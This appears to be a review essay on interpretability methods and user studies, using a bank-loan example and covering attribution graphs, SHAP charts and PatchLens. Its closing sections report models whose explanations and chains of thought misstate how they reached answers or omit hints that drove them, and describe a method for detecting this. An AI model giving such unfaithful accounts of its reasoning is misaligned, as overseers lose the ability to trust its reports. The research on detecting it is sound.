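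*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates the whole process. It records which input tokens activate each node and which output tokens the node promotes, then groups nodes with similar profiles. One language model writes a description of each group. A second model is given only the description and predicts how strongly the group responds to each token. The description is scored by how well these predictions correlate with the real values.

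On eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question, the language model's descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's for inputs (0.77 versus 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 versus 0.65). But the software generated 20 descriptions for each group and kept the best, and the judge was also a language model. A high score shows that a description helps a machine predict activations, though people might find another description clearer.

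*ADAG* also complicates the case for training new features, because Arora and colleagues find groups with recognisable roles among the original nodes of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. They cite earlier work in which circuits of original nodes were about as small as circuits of trained features. So even if superposition prevents labelling single nodes, it may still be possible to label groups of them, at least for a narrow set of prompts.

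In another experiment, they studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Switching off a group that the software had labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced harmful answers to zero. Arora and colleagues think this second group is responsible for following instructions in general, rather than for handling reminders about medicine. Every prompt in the experiment was about medication, so the data provided little evidence for choosing between the two interpretations.

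### Real mechanisms, or a good imitation

The strongest evidence that these mechanisms are real is that different methods have found the same mechanism in different models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude, Llama and Gemma all seem to identify Texas first and then its capital. When Arora and colleagues switched off the group "Dallas Texas" in Llama, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. An imitation that had only learned to produce the right answers would not predict these changes.

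*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) goes beyond single prompts. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had got the article wrong. Boosting random features did not help.

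They then boosted the same features while keeping all other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker. This suggests that the features for "accountant" work partly through later features for "say a/an", as the graph showed. Ameisen and colleagues regard this kind of indirect effect as a real test. But the interventions had little effect for nouns that take "a", the more common article. The planning features also carried only a small part of the total influence on the output, so the experiment supports a claim about one mechanism and leaves most of the calculation unexplained.

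Barez and colleagues list problems with the features themselves: some never activate, some duplicate others, some absorb part of another's role, and some change when training starts from different random numbers. The last problem is particularly awkward because if two transcoders for the same language model contain different features, those features can't simply be the model's own concepts, just as the order of h1 and h2 is not a fact about how the bank treats applicants. The survey also names false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk, and lists scalability and the fidelity of stand-in models as open problems.

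No attribution graph comes close to a complete explanation by Merry and colleagues' standard. Error terms and attention patterns have no claim attached to them, so the graph fails structural coverage, and a graph for one prompt does not show how the parts combine for another. But the standard allows partial explanations. "The model identified the state that Dallas is in and then named its capital" is a claim anyone can understand, and specialists have tested it by intervening in the model. Those tests provide considerably better evidence than a heat map or an imitation that happens to give the same answer.

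The method is least practical for people who want an explanation of an output they have received. Suppose the bank's chatbot writes the applicant a 300-token letter. Each graph covers one token and takes a specialist two hours to read, so reading them all would take 600 hours. A sensible specialist would study only a few decisive words, such as "debts", and might find no satisfying explanation for most of them. Even a good result would explain only why the chatbot wrote "debts", but the applicant wants to know why the loan network gave a score of −2.

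## What non-specialists make of the explanations they are given

Testing an explanation on its intended audience shows whether it works for them. A bank could give the loan applicant the formula, a chart of attribution scores, a view of the network's nodes, or a few sentences from a chatbot. Researchers have tested the first three on people without training in machine learning. The best evidence so far on the chatbot's sentences is about whether they are true.

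### Seeing the coefficients

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these coefficients, while others saw only the predicted prices. The researchers also varied whether the model used two or eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, everyone saw the same predicted prices, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

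The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total. The first had 1,250, some of whom had no model to help them. The others practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. This is useful, since an applicant who can predict the bank's score can work out whether paying off $5,000 would be enough. But they did not follow the model any more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's prices, although everyone would have been more accurate on average by accepting the model's figure. They did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

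The last apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for this odd combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected the model's price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result. An invented apartment has no sale price to measure the model's error against, but few buyers would pay $700,000 for two bathrooms they don't need.

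In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

Here u1 is the first estimate, u2 the final one, and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact model. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either. This time, people who saw the coefficients were as good as everyone else at correcting the strange apartment's price.

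Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this with another 800 people, some of whom were warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse, but with it there was no significant difference. Another possible cause in the first two experiments was that people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they made their own estimate. The fourth experiment left out that guess and the problem still appeared, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.

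A loan officer who sees the formula might therefore predict scores well but fail to notice that an applicant has entered a monthly income in the box for annual income. The experiments suggest two easy precautions: the officer can judge the application before seeing the score, and the software can flag unusual forms. However, the experiments used only one linear model and one task, so other models and tasks could give different results.

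### What people read into a chart of scores

A bank that can't reduce its network to a short formula can still show the applicant a bar chart of attribution scores. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested how lay people read such charts. They trained a small neural network on home-equity credit applications, using six facts about each applicant, and presented its output as a score for a higher credit card limit.

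They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each person looked at three explanations of one applicant's score: a chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a set of ICE curves. An ICE curve shows how the score changes when one fact varies and the others stay fixed. For example, when income is fixed at 4 and debts rise from 1 to 5, the loan network's scores are 2, 1, −2, −5 and −7, which are five points on an ICE curve.

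For each explanation, the interviewers asked which facts had mattered most, whether a particular fact had helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. None of the three explanations contains enough information to answer all four questions. People generally understood what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed, and they worked one out anyway.

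Four of the nine used the SHAP chart to decide which way a fact should change. One reasoned that three facts had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and had to increase. In the loan example, the debts have a Shapley value of −3.5, so by the same reasoning, the applicant should borrow more. Readers are unlikely to make that mistake with debts, whose effect on a loan is well known, but for less familiar facts in a credit file they may have only the sign to guide them.

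Seven of the nine assumed that the facts in the counterfactual had mattered most for the original score. In the worked example, the refused loan applicant could be approved by earning $20,000 more, yet all three attribution methods gave debt a larger score than income. All nine also judged importance from the ICE curves, for instance by looking for the steepest one. A steep curve shows that changing a fact would change the score a lot, not how much the fact contributed to the present score.

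Showing people all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Many stuck with the explanation they liked best and took the others as confirmation when those seemed to agree with it. A chatbot that answered questions with the appropriate chart didn't reliably help either. It never told people why they couldn't answer their question from the first chart, so they had no reason to change how they read it.

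Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when a chart cannot answer their question and why, and tested it online with 316 people. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group had only the chart and a short note about it. A second group could also question the chatbot. For a third group, the chatbot also showed an explanation that could answer the question.

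Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot's help. Six of the questions could not be answered from the chart, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of correct answers for SHAP charts. The figures for the six unanswerable questions are calculated from the other two columns.

| Group | Four answerable questions | Six unanswerable questions | All ten |
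|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 67.6% | about 37% | 49.3% |
| Chatbot explains the chart's limits | 79.2% | about 50% | 61.5% |
| Chatbot also shows a suitable explanation | 80.4% | about 73% | 76.0% |

People who had only the chart got about a third of the answerable questions wrong and about two thirds of the unanswerable ones. For ICE curves, overall accuracy rose from 40.1% with the curves alone to 49.2% with one chatbot and 72.0% with the other.

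The people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask it at least ten questions. Their improvement looks real. If they had only learned that "cannot tell" is often the right response, they would have done worse on the answerable questions, but the chatbot users with SHAP charts did better on those than the group without a chatbot. A bank would still have to persuade its customers to spend the extra time.

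Adding text to a chart can also make people feel that they understand it better. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people and doctors rated SHAP charts with and without generated text, and the lay people benefited most from text that fitted the context and was in their own language. However, participants were rating their own understanding, and Xuan and colleagues' interviews show how easily a wrong reading can convince people.

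Some experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should provide under the GDPR, were also uncomfortable with SHAP charts. One called a chart "too difficult for me", and two thought such charts might mislead people. One also said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Anyone can file a complaint, but the Court of Justice took the view that people cannot contest a decision effectively unless they understand the explanation.

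### Data scientists trust the charts too

Someone at the bank might check an explanation before it reaches a customer. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who would be qualified to do this. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and designed the task around six common problems. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age.

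Some participants examined the model with SHAP, while others got an additive model, whose charts can show each input's effect exactly. Only four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong with age 38. One who had seen the spike at that age commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

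Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists, about half of whom saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The people who saw these false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did affect them. But few people in either group voiced suspicion, and one person who saw false SHAP charts explained why they made sense. Those with the false charts rated the model about as ready for use as those with the correct ones.

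People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. This supports choosing a model that is easy to chart, though the comparison is not quite fair because the two tools explained different models. A bank also can't assume its own specialists will notice when a chart is wrong.

### Reading and changing a model's internal values

The people in these studies saw a model's coefficients, or charts of how its output depends on its inputs. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, gave lay people access to the values inside a language model. PatchLens is a web page that shows one run of the model as a grid, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Each cell displays a word or part of a word in place of the list of numbers that the model holds for that token at that layer.

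The words come from a technique called the logit lens. After its last layer, a language model multiplies its list of numbers by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and an operation called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the list h from an earlier layer l, as if the model had to answer there. In simplified form:

p(l) = softmax(W · h(l))

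Lincroft and colleagues give an example from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the most probable word for the token "Tower" is "France", and "Paris" is third. But a readable word shows only that some information is present. Later layers may overwrite that information, and they may use other information that doesn't appear among the top words.

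Activation patching tests whether the model uses the value in a cell by replacing it with the value from another run and checking whether the output changes. In the loan network, the refused applicant has h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, and the neighbour with smaller debts has h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. If we copy the neighbour's h2 into the applicant's run, the score becomes 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, which is enough for the loan. If we copy h1 instead, the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and the bank still refuses.

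The result depends on whose activation we copy. The colleague with the higher income has h1 = 4 and h2 = 1. Copying the colleague's h1 raises the applicant's score to 1, but copying h2 changes nothing. Patching therefore suits contrastive questions, such as why the applicant was refused when the colleague was not.

In PatchLens, a user makes such a copy by dragging one cell onto another. If the user drags the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 onto the last piece of "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in the city of", the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the information in that cell was enough to change the prediction, but not that the model stores the information only there or that the same place matters for other sentences.

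Lincroft and colleagues designed the tool after a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, who used short programs to apply the logit lens to a smaller Llama model. Ten finished the tutorial, and nine of them found something potentially interesting with their own prompts. For example, one student gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and then "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student saw that this might reflect a stereotype but didn't see how to draw a general conclusion from it.

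Ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heat maps, the usual way to display such results. The students were surprised that the model predicts a next token after every input token, not just the last, and discussing this took up much of the session. Some of those who had been most confident about how language models work became less confident, and one wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues think these students had become more realistic rather than more ignorant, because they were also making competent observations.

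### A trial with 61 people

Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive web page that shows how the parts of GPT-2, a small, older language model, process a sentence. According to their summary of an earlier evaluation, people who used Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read blog posts or watched videos. For the new trial, they recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned each to one of the two tools. Participants used their tool and took a quiz of 13 multiple-choice questions, which took about an hour including surveys.

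| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble with the controls | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 9% | 45% |

The difference in quiz scores was −1.22 questions (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34). The data are therefore compatible with an advantage of nearly three questions for Transformer Explainer, no difference, or an advantage of about a third of a question for PatchLens. With so few people, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. A large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely, but the trial doesn't show which tool teaches more.

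Transformer Explainer also came out ahead in other analyses of the data. One quiz question used the word "weights", which PatchLens's tutorial doesn't teach. Leaving out that question reduced the difference in scores to 0.91 of 12 questions. In a separate analysis, including six people the researchers had excluded reduced it to 0.54 of 13. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI at the start, but adjusting for the groups' initial differences did not reduce the gap.

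The trial also had no untaught group and no quiz beforehand, so it can't show whether either tool taught anyone anything. Both groups did much better than the average of 3.25 correct answers expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week and may have known many of the answers already. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and others that shows why an untaught group matters. Scores on questions about language models fell after a tutorial, but they also fell among people who had no tutorial, so the tutorial alone can't have caused the fall.

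PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67%, but the two groups rated their own understanding almost equally. PatchLens users rated themselves higher than their quiz results would suggest on six of the nine topics, while Transformer Explainer users did so on one. This may be a sign of overconfidence, but the evidence is weak because it compares ratings on a five-point scale with quiz scores, and 15 people gave themselves the same rating on every topic.

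The two groups differed most clearly in how they used the tools. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts and wrote 78 of them from scratch, while nearly all the prompts in the Transformer Explainer group just added words to that tool's opening sentence. This is partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial encourages people to try their own. Many of the new prompts also copied the tutorial's question forms with different content, such as "Cats are made up of small mice. Dogs are made up of small". Writing prompts shows that people were engaged, but the group that wrote more did not score higher.

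The quiz tested general knowledge of how language models work, and nobody had to explain a particular output. The closest measure was a survey item, given before and after the session, on which people rated their agreement that they could explain why a model had given one answer and not another. Agreement rose for more PatchLens users, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. So we still don't know whether looking inside a model helps lay people understand an answer they have received.

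It is also unclear whether knowing how a model works makes people use it more wisely. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study in which a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limits did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations and led them to ignore correct ones more often. In another study, a two-hour workshop improved how accurately people judged a chatbot's answers.

### Asking the model why

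Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer will ask it. The correct response to one question in the PatchLens quiz was that the model generates this explanation like any other text and doesn't retrieve it from a record of its internal steps. That question belonged to one of the three topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest.

When a user asks a model "Why did you say that?", the same network that produced the original statement generates the answer. Its input is the conversation plus the question, and this text contains no record of the earlier computations. The network does recompute the activations for the earlier tokens, and attention can carry some of that information forward. An accurate report is therefore possible in principle, but nothing in the model's design requires one.

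Ordinary training doesn't require a model's explanation of its output to match the computation that produced it. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model's text resembles the examples or earns good ratings. The people who wrote the examples and gave the ratings usually couldn't see a trace of that computation, so they could only reward an explanation for sounding right.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate places the sum between, say, 88 and 97, only 95 fits both results. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and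 add the tens.

The model was trained on many descriptions of the school method, so it unsurprisingly repeats one when asked. This is a good answer for someone who wants to check the sum, because following the steps gives 95. But it fails the accuracy condition in Merry and colleagues' definition as an account of what the network did. The traced method comes from a replacement model and could be wrong in its details, but it is supported by much more evidence than the model's own description.

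A bank could also use a language model to explain scores from another network. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose that generative AI should help professionals see why a recommendation makes sense, and ask how to keep such explanations faithful. Some good reasons to refuse an applicant with $30,000 of debt may have played no part in the loan network's calculation. The language model could give the actual reason if the bank's software supplied a tested counterfactual, such as the $6,700 of debt, and the model reported it correctly.

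### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation written after an answer can't have influenced it. But many language models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so the reasoning can be part of the calculation that produces the answer. Reasoning in steps has substantially improved results in mathematics, programming and logic, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

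A model's answer can still depend on something that its written reasoning leaves out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

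These figures cover only one type of omission, in cases where the hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that 75% or 61% of all written reasoning is false. Both models also date from early 2025. An important advantage of the test is that it can catch a missing reason by changing the input and observing the output, without anyone having to interpret the model's internal features. It also shows why an applicant should be wary of reasoning that never mentions a postcode, since the postcode could still have affected the result.

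Judging reasoning by its quality doesn't solve the problem. Shen and colleagues point out that every step can be correct and lead to the correct answer without reflecting how the model reached it. They try to detect this in individual pieces of reasoning. For each sentence, their program looks for tokens where the model was uncertain what to write next. It measures the uncertainty by the entropy:

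H = −Σ p_j · log p_j

Here p_j is the probability of token j. H is about 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and about 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. The program discards the tokens with the lowest entropy, replaces each of the others with an alternative, and lets the model finish the sentence again. It keeps the tokens whose replacement most changes the meaning of the sentence and the model's later predictions, giving extra weight to those with high entropy. Then it traces a circuit for each token it kept, which takes much less computation than tracing one for every token.

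The program next builds two graphs, one for the circuits and one for the displayed sentences, each with one node per sentence. The further apart the graphs are, the higher the program estimates the probability that the reasoning is unfaithful. Shen and colleagues report that, on four sets of examples, this worked better than the existing methods they compared it with.

The comparison is less direct than it sounds because both sides depend on the model's internal values. The circuits come from an approximation of the model, and the program represents the sentences by averaging the model's activations. The method also gives only a distance, which could alert someone that a chain of thought may be unreliable but wouldn't show them what the model actually did.

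Written reasoning can still be informative, especially when a problem is hard. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran similar experiments in 2025 with clues that took several steps to work out. The models' written reasoning almost always showed that they had used the clue. This fits the structure of the graph, because one run has a fixed number of layers. The model can adopt a professor's suggestion directly in one run, but the run may not have enough layers for a long calculation. For that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again in the next run. A reason such as "your debts were too high" takes no long calculation, so a chatbot could write it without going through any of the steps that led to the refusal.
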